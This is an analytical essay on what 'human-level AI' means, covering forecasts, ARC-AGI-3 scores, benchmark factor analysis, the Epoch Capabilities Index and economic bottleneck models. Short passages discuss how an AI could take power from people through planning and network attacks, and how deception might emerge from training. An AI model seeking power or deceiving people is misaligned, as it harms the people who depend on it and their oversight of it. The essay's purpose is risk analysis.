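The best reason to use people as the yardstick is that human abilities have proved sufficient to run the world economy, do science and build weapons, so a machine that matched all of them could in principle do the same. There is no comparable proof for any other list of abilities. The economist Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, similarly argues that in research a human skill serves as an "existence proof" that a task is feasible and useful. He also credits human-like intelligence with coping well with unexpected problems, which often defeat specialised technology. The yardstick is also easy to explain, because even a legislator who has never heard of a benchmark has a fair idea of what a competent accountant or chemist can do.

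This argument shows that the full set of human abilities is enough, but not that a machine needs all of them. People owe their power to only some of their skills. For example, they are much better at recognising faces than at recognising other objects, but an AI that was bad at recognising faces could still be good at chemistry.

Game-playing programs have won without matching the skills that people rely on. When computers first beat the world's best chess players, the grandmasters very probably still had better intuition about positions, but the computers won because they could search through far more sequences of moves. Go programs that could beat any professional could still lose to amateurs who knew to slowly surround a group of the program's stones, a threat that a decent human player would notice. Before these programs existed, an expert might well have said that nobody could reach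 the top in Go without being able to spot such a threat.

An AI's weakness is therefore reassuring only if the feared outcome requires the missing skill and the AI has no substitute for it. The games are imperfect evidence for this, because their rules never change and a weakness may hurt an AI more in business or war. An opponent can also exploit a blind spot, but must find it first.

### What "human-level" stands in for

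People usually care about human-level AI because of what they expect it to lead to, such as faster research, a seizure of power, economic upheaval or a machine that deserves moral consideration. Each of these outcomes has its own requirements.

An AI scientist with poor judgement about which questions are promising might compensate by pursuing hundreds at once and sorting the results. If some step still needed a person, that step would eventually limit the pace, but partial automation might by then have brought full automation much closer. Human-level ability is also not clearly sufficient for dramatic acceleration, because a machine exactly as good as one researcher would add only one researcher's work. Any dramatic acceleration would have to come from ways that machines differ from people, such as their ease of copying and very broad knowledge.

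To take power from people, an AI would need to recognise that power served its goals, keep a plan going over time and have some means of coercion, perhaps attacks on computer networks. It would not need emotions or a deep appreciation of poetry. The newsletter AI Snake Oil distinguishes an AI's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its environment. Power depends on what people let the system do, which tests of ability cannot check. The newsletter gives the example of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who describes "powerful AI" partly by its capabilities, such as proving unsolved theorems, and partly by its permissions, such as ordering materials and directing experiments. A weaker AI in charge of a power grid could do far more harm than one with human-level ability but no access to anything outside its computer.

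AI could change the economy by doing office work well, even if it could do no physical work. Requiring AI to match people at everything would overlook this possibility, because jobs combine very different tasks. AI may read mammograms better than a radiologist, but Brynjolfsson counts twenty-six other tasks in the job, including comforting worried patients. He and two colleagues examined 950 occupations and found that machine learning could do some of the tasks in most occupations, but could not do every task in any of them. That study dates from 2018, before modern language models, so the finding about whole jobs may no longer hold.

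Brynjolfsson also uses a thought experiment to question whether human-level performance would be enough to make AI transformative. Suppose an inventor in ancient Greece had built machines to do every existing job, from herding sheep to chanting over the sick. The Greeks would have had endless leisure and free goods such as pottery, but nothing like modern health or living standards, because most of the value created since then came from new goods. The example works only if nobody in Greece was inventing things, or if the machines could not do that job too. It shows that "all human tasks" is a weaker condition than it sounds when it covers only the tasks people already do, and that the ability to invent matters more than the other tasks.

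Moral status has the least to do with human-level ability. Most people think they owe something to animals, which cannot do most of what humans can, so human-level ability is not necessary for moral status. Nobody knows whether it would be sufficient, since there is no established link between competence and the capacity to suffer. Because developers train language models on human writing, a model may describe pain convincingly whether or not it feels any.

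### How definitions move forecasts

Forecasts also vary widely with the definition of "human-level". AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed machine learning researchers about two milestones. The first, "high-level machine intelligence", is AI that can, unaided, "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The second, "full automation of labor", is reached once people could build machines that beat human workers on both quality and cost in every occupation. Both definitions concern what machines could do, whether or not companies adopt them. Since an occupation consists of tasks, a machine that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, so the second milestone should come no later than the first.

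AI Impacts published the latest round of its survey of researchers in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the survey, says the researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by 2042 and the automation of all occupations a 50% chance by 2098. The survey team said it was unclear why this 56-year gap was so large, though the different definitions and ways of asking may have contributed. For comparison, the forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved by 19 years, from 2061 to 2042, in the eight years between the 2016 survey and this one.

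*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports the gap as more than 69 years in the 2023 round, but it describes high-level machine intelligence as able to do most professions at a typical human's level, a much lower bar than AI Impacts set. A reader who relied on this description would wrongly conclude that the researchers sensibly gave a later date to a harder task.

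The survey has other limits. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at leading venues, but analysed 1,580 responses. The survey's authors think researchers at the most advanced AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at such venues.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI in more detail, as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system may cost up to five times as much to run as human labour. In April and May 2026 the institute surveyed AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system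 existed. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Without that assumption, the 50% date would be later.

| Milestone | Whom the AI must beat | Work covered | Cost limit | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence (AI Impacts) | Human workers | Every task | Cheaper than people | 2042 |
| Full automation of labour (AI Impacts) | Human workers | Every occupation | Cheaper than people | 2098 |
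| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | A 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards | 90% of useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical job | Five times the cost of human labour | 2050, if before 2100 |

The institute's date is later than 2042, even though its definition leaves out physical work and allows a much higher price, which might suggest an earlier date. The tougher comparison with top professionals may explain part of the difference, but the two groups also consist of different people, who answered different questions more than a year apart.

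Criteria that are easier to check than "every task" can be a long way from the ability that someone wants to know about. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours' review of expert forecasts, considers the definition of AGI on the forecasting website Metaculus both too strict and too loose. The definition includes a robotics requirement, which could take AI longer to meet than learning to do remote office work or help with research. But it doesn't cover long projects or original scientific insight, so an AI could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs. A separate Metaculus question about "human-machine intelligence parity" relies on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science, as AI Snake Oil notes.

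In an online poll of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews in October 2026, 22.3% said AGI already existed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news article. The poll defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. The sample is too small to draw many conclusions about the whole field. Still, the result is a reason to be careful about using "human-level AI by 2050" as a date for planning, because some specialists would say such AI already exists.

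### ARC-AGI-3 and the gap that closed

ARC Prize instead designed ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar games, around things that people can do and AI cannot, to measure what it calls the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI. It tested the games on about 500 members of the public, whom it did not select for skill at puzzles, and found that people could solve every game.

When ARC Prize released the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in March 2026, the best score by a leading AI model was 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% later that spring. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* compares this with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Both scores come from ARC Prize's standard software, or "harness". Many press reports,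 including The Next Web's own, had instead compared Sol's 7.8% with the 99.9% Astra scored using an adapter for OpenAI's models.

Astra was efficient as well as successful. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, on 96% of levels, Astra with the adapter took fewer actions than the median for people who completed the level. ARC Prize had expected AI to need more exploration than people even when it solved a game, and acknowledges that this was wrong.

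Astra's run on the standard harness, however, cost about $26,000. At the rates ARC Prize paid its human testers, that would have covered nearly 1,500 attempts, even with a bonus for completing every game. An official would therefore have to decide whether matching human skill is enough to count as "human-level", regardless of cost.

ARC Prize did not call Astra AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove that a system had this ability. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of life lacks. Mike Knoop, a co-founder, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". ARC Prize had stated the test's limits in advance, so it did not change its standard after seeing the result. But ARC-AGI-3 was already the third benchmark in its series, and the organisation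 is planning the next. A series of tests like this suits research better than law, which needs a threshold that remains meaningful when a system crosses it.

The low scores before September were not a good reason for reassurance either. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) states that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, including the cycle double cover conjecture, though it did badly at games that untrained people can finish. OpenAI blamed the test software for much of the poor result, and reported that the score tripled when the model could retain its reasoning and condense long conversations. Either the score understated the model's ability, as OpenAI claims, or a model can do original mathematics without a skill that most people have. In both cases, someone who used the score to judge how close AI was to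 doing advanced research would have worried too little.

### Human-like inner workings

Researchers who ask whether AI is human-like inside want to know whether a system understands causes, makes plans and learns skills in the way people do. They can't tell from its behavior alone, because the same behavior can have different internal causes. AI Snake Oil explains that they have struggled to turn the question into a test because what happens inside a model is hard to observe or describe.

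Tests for human-like inner qualities usually rely on behaviour as a substitute. In 1950 Alan Turing suggested asking whether a machine could imitate a person so well that their answers were indistinguishable. Developers have since found ways to pass such tests without producing the inner qualities that the testers hoped to detect. René Descartes had earlier proposed looking for failures. He wrote that a machine might do some things as well as people but would inevitably fail at others, revealing that it did not act from understanding. By this standard, the uneven abilities of current models count against them. But people also have odd gaps in their abilities, and a failure shows that something is missing without identifying what it is.

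Astra's games show how little of a model's reasoning an observer can see. ARC Prize could read the model's notes, which recorded positions, rules and planned moves in a compact algebraic shorthand and resemble those of a careful puzzle solver. But the model's best scores depended on software that preserved a reasoning state ARC Prize could not see.

Even if we could reliably test whether an AI resembles a human internally, we would learn little about how dangerous it is. Demis Hassabis described a DeepMind chess program as playing in "a third, almost alien, way", neither like a human nor like an ordinary program. The computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer thought it was superior because it had not learned from people. Drexler argues more generally that intelligent systems need not resemble minds, and that human-like skills do not imply human-like goals. If so, an AI could have a politician's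 skills without being ambitious, or a nurse's skills without being kind.

A model's inner workings are relevant to safety. A system that concealed a harmful goal would be dangerous, and researchers would have good reason to look inside it for signs of the goal, but they would not have to settle whether it pursued the goal as a person would. Inner resemblance to humans matters more in the debate about moral status, since people infer that animals can suffer partly from their similarities to humans.

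### Human-like behaviour

A human-like manner can do harm even when a machine has very little ability. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT wrote ELIZA, a simple program that mostly turned people's statements back into questions. Its replies were enough like a listener's that some users confided in it and felt that it understood them, although it had no understanding.

Modern chatbots give people much more reason to make this mistake. People often judge how much someone knows by how fluently and confidently they speak, but a language model can be as fluent when it is wrong as when it is right, so users may trust it too much. A chatbot that seems affectionate, remembers personal details and never gets tired may also encourage a lonely person to depend on it. In both cases the resemblance to a person contributes to the harm, because the same information in a plain table would be less likely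 to inspire trust or attachment.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey on how AI would affect Americans over the next twenty years, 68.4% of experts, 66.7% of the public and 50.9% of superforecasters expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. Experts were more optimistic about problem-solving, which 72.7% thought AI would improve. These are predictions about AI as a whole, so they do not measure how many people have become dependent on chatbots, or separate the effect of a human-like manner from that of spending more time with machines.

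Outward behaviour is the easiest of the three kinds of resemblance to control. A company can change a chatbot's voice, stop it from claiming to have feelings or make it remind users that it is a program. China has already made rules for human-like AI services. But such measures address only some dangers. For example, giving an AI that designs viruses an impersonal manner would not make it safer.

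### The Turing Trap

Brynjolfsson thinks the ambition to imitate people is itself dangerous for economic reasons. In *The Turing Trap* he uses "human-like" for machines that replicate human abilities, and he avoids "human-level" because it suggests that intelligence lies on a single scale. He contrasts human-like machines, which are good substitutes for workers, with machines that augment people by enabling them to do new things, as a bulldozer lets builders do far more than they could with a shovel.

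His argument begins with bargaining power. Employers need what their workers know, and much of that knowledge is in the workers' heads, where nobody else can own it. This spreads economic power across many people. Once a machine holds the same knowledge, its owner can copy it and do without the workers, who lose both their income and their say in decisions. A government could in principle share the gains, but people whose work nobody needs would have little power to insist on it. Concentrated wealth tends to bring concentrated political power, and the trap is that the majority may then have no means of improving its position.

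Brynjolfsson identifies three groups with reasons to favour imitation anyway:

- Researchers like to copy human skills because they know the task is possible.
- Managers can cut costs by replacing one human task at a time, without redesigning the business.
- In the United States, lawmakers tax labour more heavily than capital. In 2021 the top federal rate was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains.

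He regards this as a missed opportunity as well as a risk. Hourly pay has risen more than tenfold since 1820, which he credits largely to technology that made workers more productive. About 60% of workers are now in occupations that did not exist in 1940. He would remove the incentives that favour automation rather than slow AI down, and he would replace the Turing test with benchmarks that score machines on how well they help people do things nobody could do alone.

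Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023), in *The Turing Transformation*, reply that a machine built to copy a human task often augments somebody else. They argue that its effect on inequality depends on whose tasks it takes over. The Rotman School of Management published a plainer version, summarized as "One worker’s automation is another’s augmentation." If software could diagnose illness as well as a specialist, the specialist's skill would lose some of its value because it would be less scarce, but a nurse who used the software could do more and perhaps earn more. A tool that augmented only the best-paid specialists would increase inequality. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that copying human performance need not harm jobs or equality.

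This is a strong objection to using resemblance to humans as a guide to economic harm, and Brynjolfsson partly concedes it in his essay. He doubts that any official could tell in advance which technologies augment people and which replace them, because most do some of each and the result depends on how companies use them. AI Snake Oil adds that people move to other tasks as machines take over the old ones.

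These replies are less convincing if machines come to do nearly every task as cheaply as people can. The nurse gains from the diagnostic software only while patients still need a nurse, and workers can move to new tasks only while there are tasks that machines can't do. If machines reached that point, Brynjolfsson's warning about bargaining power would apply in full. But it would apply equally to many narrow services that were not at all human-like, if they replaced the same workers and had the same few owners.

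## Whether AI abilities improve together

An AI could do great harm without being general or human-like, but a high score for general ability might still be a useful warning. If models get better at designing viruses and deceiving people whenever they get better at mathematics and programming, officials could watch one overall score and take precautions before it gets too high. But if a dangerous ability can improve without the others, officials relying on that score will miss the first systems that have it.

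Krakovna expects the development of different AI abilities to be correlated because all of them probably increase with scale, meaning larger models trained on more data with more computing power. Her list for general AI systems includes long-term planning, scientific research, manipulation and deception, though she writes that developers could achieve any of these alone. She made this claim in an essay urging people to talk about "capabilities" instead of "intelligence" when they discuss catastrophic risk.

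One reader objected that the new word leads people to ask why anyone would build an AI that is good at deception, since a developer could apparently just leave that capability out. The reader doubted that leaving it out would be so easy, because open-ended training might produce the ability by accident. Someone replied in agreement, arguing that deception arises as a side effect of building language models that are useful to people and good at modelling the world.

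### How to look for a common factor

Researchers study whether abilities rise together with factor analysis and related methods. These go back to the psychologist Charles Spearman, who observed in 1904 that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. In the AI version, models take the place of people and benchmarks take the place of mental tests. The simplest method is principal component analysis:

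1. Make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
2. Rescale the columns so that they all have the same average and the same spread.
3. Calculate the correlation between every pair of columns. A correlation of 1 means that the scores rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means that they have no such relationship.
4. Find the weighted sum of the columns that accounts for as much as possible of the variation between models. This is the first component.
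5. Look for further components in what is left, and ignore any that are no larger than those in a table of random numbers.

If k benchmarks all have the same correlation r with one another, and r is not negative, the first component's share of the variation is:

(1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k

With twelve unrelated benchmarks the share would be one twelfth, or about 8%. With a correlation of 0.79 it would be about 81%.

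Factor analysis in the strict sense also separates the variation that benchmarks share from the variation specific to each one. According to *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), researchers interpret the shared part as a common underlying ability. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes a version that divides each score into three parts: general ability, an ability specific to that benchmark, and error. This version assumes that the first two are independent, which the paper considers unlikely.

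### What the studies found

*One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) compared leading models' scores on twelve benchmarks, taken from a public leaderboard on 6 July 2026. Complete results existed for 96 configurations, each one model at one reasoning setting. The benchmarks covered academic knowledge, scientific programming, finding information in long documents, following instructions and tasks that resemble paid work. Scores on every pair of benchmarks were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79.

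Other studies also find one dominant factor, but the share of the variation in scores that it explains differs between them. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) has the largest sample of models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) uses data from the same leaderboard company as Zhu. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, had complete scores for only a few models. The lowest share comes from *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI. Epoch used more varied tests, including video, computer use and a factory-building game, and had to estimate missing scores.

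| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variation due to the first component or factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | 79% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Those created since 2023 | About half |

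In people, the first component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation, according to Krakauer. The higher share in language models doesn't necessarily mean that they have more of a general ability than people do, because it could come from mixing models from 2023 and 2026 in one table. Spelling and the high jump are unrelated skills, but in a table that mixed children of six and sixteen, the older children would do better at both, and at arithmetic, so one component would account for most of the differences.

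Zhu tried to remove this effect by adjusting every score for the model's release date. The first of three factors accounted for 74.5% of the shared variation before the adjustment and 59.6% after it. The sample was too small to measure this drop precisely, and the 95% interval includes no drop. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), a thesis by Ryan Kearns, had earlier adjusted for model size instead, and Zhu reports that the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Abilities therefore still appear to be correlated among models of similar age or size, but less strongly.

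If general ability and a dangerous skill reliably rise together, one can be used as an early warning of the other, even if they rise together only because both improve over time. Benchmark scores also contain information that release dates don't. Zhu hid each of the four work-related benchmarks in turn and tried to predict the results. Release date and scale explained about 46% of the differences between models, while the average of the other benchmarks explained 77%. Three separate factors explained 81%, but they did worse than the average when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees.

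The rest of the variation is partly noise and partly real differences in what models are good at. Epoch AI found a second component, only borderline significant, on which models score high if they are relatively good at long computer tasks and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because a colleague of the author recognised the pattern as a description of Anthropic's Claude models. Krakauer's second component, which explained 7% of the variation, separated programming and school-level arithmetic from harder mathematics and science.

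The number of factors found depends on the method as well as the models. One early analysis of 29 models found three, and *From Benchmarks to Skills* found eight among 60 models. A factor describes only the benchmarks used to compute it. Zhu's twelve benchmarks do not test deception or weapons design, so applying the result to those abilities is an extrapolation.

### Why scores rise together

Epoch AI offers two possible explanations. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but customers want models that do many things, so developers pay to develop all of the abilities. The benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

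The early success of general language models against specialised programs resembled the deep world, while AlphaGo, which could only play Go, resembled the contingent one. Epoch AI considers Claudiness a little evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. It finds developers' heavy spending on specialised training data more persuasive. Even this is not decisive, because the resulting skills might still carry over to other tasks.

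The distinction affects whether developers can leave out dangerous abilities. In a deep world, they can only hold back the whole model or restrict its use. In a contingent world, they could often leave out a dangerous ability, and it would appear when somebody decided to pay for it. An official in that world should watch training data and spending more closely than a general score. Even then, deception would be hard to leave out, because predicting what people believe is useful in teaching, sales and negotiation, and customers will pay for those.

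### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) turns the common factor into a single running score. Epoch AI's *Overview* counts 41 benchmarks in it. No model has taken all of them, so an average would be unfair to models that took the harder ones. The method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced, instead estimates the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. Models that took the same tests provide the links between old benchmarks and new ones. The formula is:

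Expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Each benchmark also has a slope, which determines how fast scores change around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of two benchmarks with a difficulty of 145.4. As a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score goes from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI rates a model only if it has at least four informative scores.

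A single score can't show how models with the same score differ. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) shows that Claude models have generally done better at software engineering and worse at mathematics than their index scores suggest. An index also doesn't measure skills that its benchmarks leave out. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the general index includes almost no cybersecurity tests, so the group built a separate index with 34 additional ones.

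Epoch AI rescales the separate indexes for mathematics, software and cybersecurity to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so they cannot show whether one field is improving faster over the long run. They can still reveal a sudden jump, or a model that is unusually good in one field.

### Uneven ability

High correlations do not rule out very uneven ability. A correlation compares models with one another, so it could be perfect if models improved at mathematics and counting in step, even if every model was better than professors at mathematics and worse than small children at counting. Ethan Mollick and his co-authors coined the term "jagged frontier" for this unevenness in 2023, as he recalls in One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI*.

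Helen Toner's October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* described several cases of uneven AI abilities. Models that answered about half of a set of PhD-level science questions in 2024 had trouble counting how often two lines crossed. Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop for its employees. The model chose stock, set prices and made sales, but it passed up an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15, and sold metal cubes at a loss because it had not checked what they cost.

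Toner, who works at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gave four reasons why unevenness may last:

- Developers can train a model hard on tasks with answers that are easy to check, such as mathematics and code. Business strategy may take years to prove right or wrong.
- A programmer can paste a whole code base into a model. Much of what a university's finance officer knows lies in outdated guidance, awkward websites and relationships with colleagues.
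- Scientists usually want their AI to succeed, but criminals and enemy forces will try to make it fail.
- Physical work is harder for AI than office work, and many jobs that look purely mental depend on experience with real objects and places.

Many people expect the gaps to close. They argue that AI will eventually automate AI research and then fix its remaining weaknesses, or that companies will be able to hire an AI as a complete remote worker. Toner accepts they may be right. She also thinks AI could surpass people at most or all things in the long run, and could be very disruptive before then. But she objects to ignoring the years in between, when the order in which abilities arrive affects who gains power and who can respond. For example, if AI learns to attack computer networks long before it learns to defend them, people could be harmed before defenses catch up.

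Some gaps have closed quickly. The gap that ARC-AGI-3 measures shrank greatly in about six months, and in Epoch AI's comparison, two recent Claude models' mathematics scores are within one point of their general level. But Claude's advantage in software has persisted through most generations, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that AI struggled to learn from experience in a complex board game.

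Krakauer suggests that AI abilities have started to become less correlated. On four benchmarks, the first component's share of the variation in scores fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released from September 2024, when models trained for long reasoning arrived. He acknowledges that the second figure comes from only four models, too few to confirm a change.

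This record fits the view that developers close a gap when they can measure it and have a reason to spend money on it, but there is too little evidence to be sure. The record does not show that scale alone closes gaps. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring each model's profile of strengths and weaknesses directly, which would at least let researchers see whether the profiles are becoming more even.

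### How much warning an index would give

If a model's abilities are uneven, a government that relies on the general index could act too late. Suppose it decides to act when the best model reaches 160, because it believes that models at that level have some dangerous skill, but models in fact gain the skill at 150. This 10-point lead is hypothetical, since nobody has measured one for most dangerous skills. If the best model's score rises 15 points a year, the skill arrives 10 ÷ 15 of a year, or 8 months, before the government acts.

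| Hypothetical position of the skill | Index rises 15 points a year | Index rises 6 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points behind | Arrives 4 months after the signal | Arrives 10 months after the signal |
| 5 points ahead | Arrives 4 months before the signal | Arrives 10 months before the signal |
| 10 points ahead | Arrives 8 months before the signal | Arrives 20 months before the signal |
| 20 points ahead | Arrives 16 months before the signal | Arrives 40 months before the signal |

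Both rates are realistic. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, but only 6 points a year among models that do not use extended reasoning. Slower progress means the skill exists for longer without a signal, but it also gives people more time to notice the skill in other ways.

The result is similar using actual release dates. GPT-5, which scored 150, came out on 7 August 2025. The first model above 160 in Epoch AI's list was GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.7 and came out on 23 April 2026. With the same imaginary 10-point lead, the government would have been eight and a half months late. Even then, it could not have been sure the model had passed the threshold, because the 90% interval for its score was 159.0 to 164.9.

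The government could easily handle a known and steady lead by acting at 150 instead. An unknown or changing lead is harder to handle, because officials can find it only by testing for the dangerous skill itself. Once they have such a test, they no longer need the index to determine whether a model has the skill, though it can still help them decide which models to test first.

One ability's lead over others can change abruptly. In November 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks AI could complete was doubling every 8 months. It shortened the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026, and two later models exceeded both trends. However, according to Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance*, the institute thought that one of them, Claude Mythos Preview, had probably advanced as a by-product of general gains in autonomy, reasoning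 and coding. If so, general improvement drove the dangerous skill, but a forecast from the earlier trend would still have predicted it later than it arrived.

### Models trained on one kind of data

Nearly all the evidence for a common factor comes from language models that developers built to do many things. Their abilities could be correlated because the same broad training covers them all, so the correlation is weak evidence about models trained only on genetic sequences or protein structures.

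Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may score low on its index despite being very capable in their own field. In a mild example from its list, DeepSeek Coder 33B, a language model for programming, scored 95.6, while Yi-34B, a general model of similar size released on the same day in November 2023, scored 117.0. The scores do not show which model was better at programming.

Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* predicts that if progress stays uneven, the first society-wide risks will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre elsewhere. It points to biological models, which many organisations are already building. The benchmark studies cannot test this prediction because they include few such models. A model that only predicts protein structures, for example, would not have the four scores needed to appear on the index.

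## How much work must be automated to transform the economy

A model that was superhuman in one field and mediocre elsewhere could cause a disaster, but it would probably not start a second industrial revolution by itself. The economist Charles Jones (2026) explains both points in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* with the idea of "weak links", steps that limit the result of a process however well the other steps go. Computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Growth speeds up only when machines have taken over the vast majority of these steps, so the large gains come late. Harm can come sooner, because damage to one link, such as the financial system's software, may be enough to make the whole system fail.

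### The bottleneck formula

Suppose that building a house takes ten tasks of equal size, that one worker does each, and that extra bricklaying cannot make up for missing plumbing. If machines do nine of the tasks for free, all ten workers can do the tenth and build ten times as many houses. The task that people still do limits how many houses they can build, so output would not rise if the nine workers whose tasks were automated did not move to it.

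In practice, one task can partly replace another. A builder with free machine-cut panels might design houses that need less plastering. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written here as e. When one task becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, producers use about e% more of it relative to the other. At e = 0 they use all tasks in fixed proportions. As long as e is below 1, every task is essential, because even unlimited amounts of the others produce only a limited total. If a share s of tasks becomes free and the workers move to the rest, then:

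New output ÷ old output = (1 − s)^(−1/(1 − e))

The formula follows from a standard way of combining tasks into total output. Let r = (1 − e) ÷ e. Raise the amount of each task to the power −r, take the average over all tasks, and raise the result to the power −1/r.

1. Before automation, workers do an amount 1 of every task, so output is 1.
2. The free tasks grow without limit. A very large number raised to a negative power is practically zero, so these tasks add nothing to the average and no longer hold output back.
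3. The workers crowd into the remaining share, 1 − s, and do 1/(1 − s) of each task there.
4. The average is now (1 − s) × (1 − s)^r, or (1 − s)^(1 + r). Raising it to the power −1/r gives the formula, since (1 + r) ÷ r equals 1/(1 − e).

| Share of tasks automated | Output at e = 0 | Output at e = 0.3 | Output at e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 2.7 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 27 times | 100 times |
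| 99% | 100 times | 720 times | 10,000 times |

In every column, raising automation from 90% to 99% of tasks multiplies output by as much as automating the first 90% did. This is the strongest economic argument for watching how broad AI's abilities are, since automating the last few human tasks adds more output than automating all the earlier ones. But it does not show that AI must do everything to transform the economy. A tenfold rise in output, roughly the rise in hourly pay since 1820, is a reasonable proxy for change on the scale of the industrial revolution. By the formula, this requires automating 90% of tasks at e = 0, 80% at e = 0.3 and 68% at e = 0.5.

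These figures tend to overstate AI's effect on output. The formula treats all tasks as equally important and assumes that a redundant translator can become an electrician at no cost, and that capital, energy and materials never run short. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) uses a version in which machines are scarce. In that version, with 90% of tasks automated and e = 0.5, machines able to do ten times the work of the original workforce would raise output to only 11 times its original level, rather than 100 times.

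The formula also describes a change in the level of output, not a lasting rate of growth. Once the workers have moved, output stays at its new level until something else raises it. But Erdil and Besiroglu point out in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) that a large enough change looks like very fast growth if it happens quickly. A hundredfold rise would mean growth of 26% a year if it took twenty years, and under 5% if it took a century.

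### Weak links in the American economy

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, tried to measure how weak links have shaped growth so far. They estimate that machines did 33% of the tasks in the US private business sector in 1950 and 81% in 2023. With e = 0.3, the value they prefer, the bottleneck formula implies that this automation raised output per worker sixfold, or about 2.5% a year. An economy can evidently automate most of its work over seventy years without explosive growth.

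They also estimated that if businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while existing machines kept improving, the private sector would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. Improving the machines for already automated tasks soon stops helping much, because the other tasks limit output.

The estimates rest on what Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement". They asked ChatGPT's research tool to list the tasks in each industry and judge how far businesses had automated each one in different years. If automation went half as fast as ChatGPT reported, machines might have improved as little as 0.1 percentage points a year faster than workers, instead of at least 3.6. The draft is also marked as preliminary.

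Their calculation of the value of one superhuman skill relies less on ChatGPT. Software accounts for about 2% of US output. If AI did all the software industry's work with unlimited productivity, output would rise by about 2% at e = 0.5, and by less at e = 0.3. If AI did the same for all cognitive work, which they estimate to be a third of the economy, output would rise by 18% at e = 0.3.

These gains are so small partly because Jones and Tonetti's formula, which has the exponent −e/(1 − e), leaves out the benefit of moving workers to the tasks that remain. In the simple economy above, where all the workers move, automating a third of tasks at e = 0.3 would raise output by 78%. The 18% is therefore closer to a short-run estimate, while the 78% is closer to what might follow once office workers had found other jobs. Both are far smaller than the gains of the industrial revolution, so in this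 model even automating all office work would not change the economy on that scale without further automation or new inventions.

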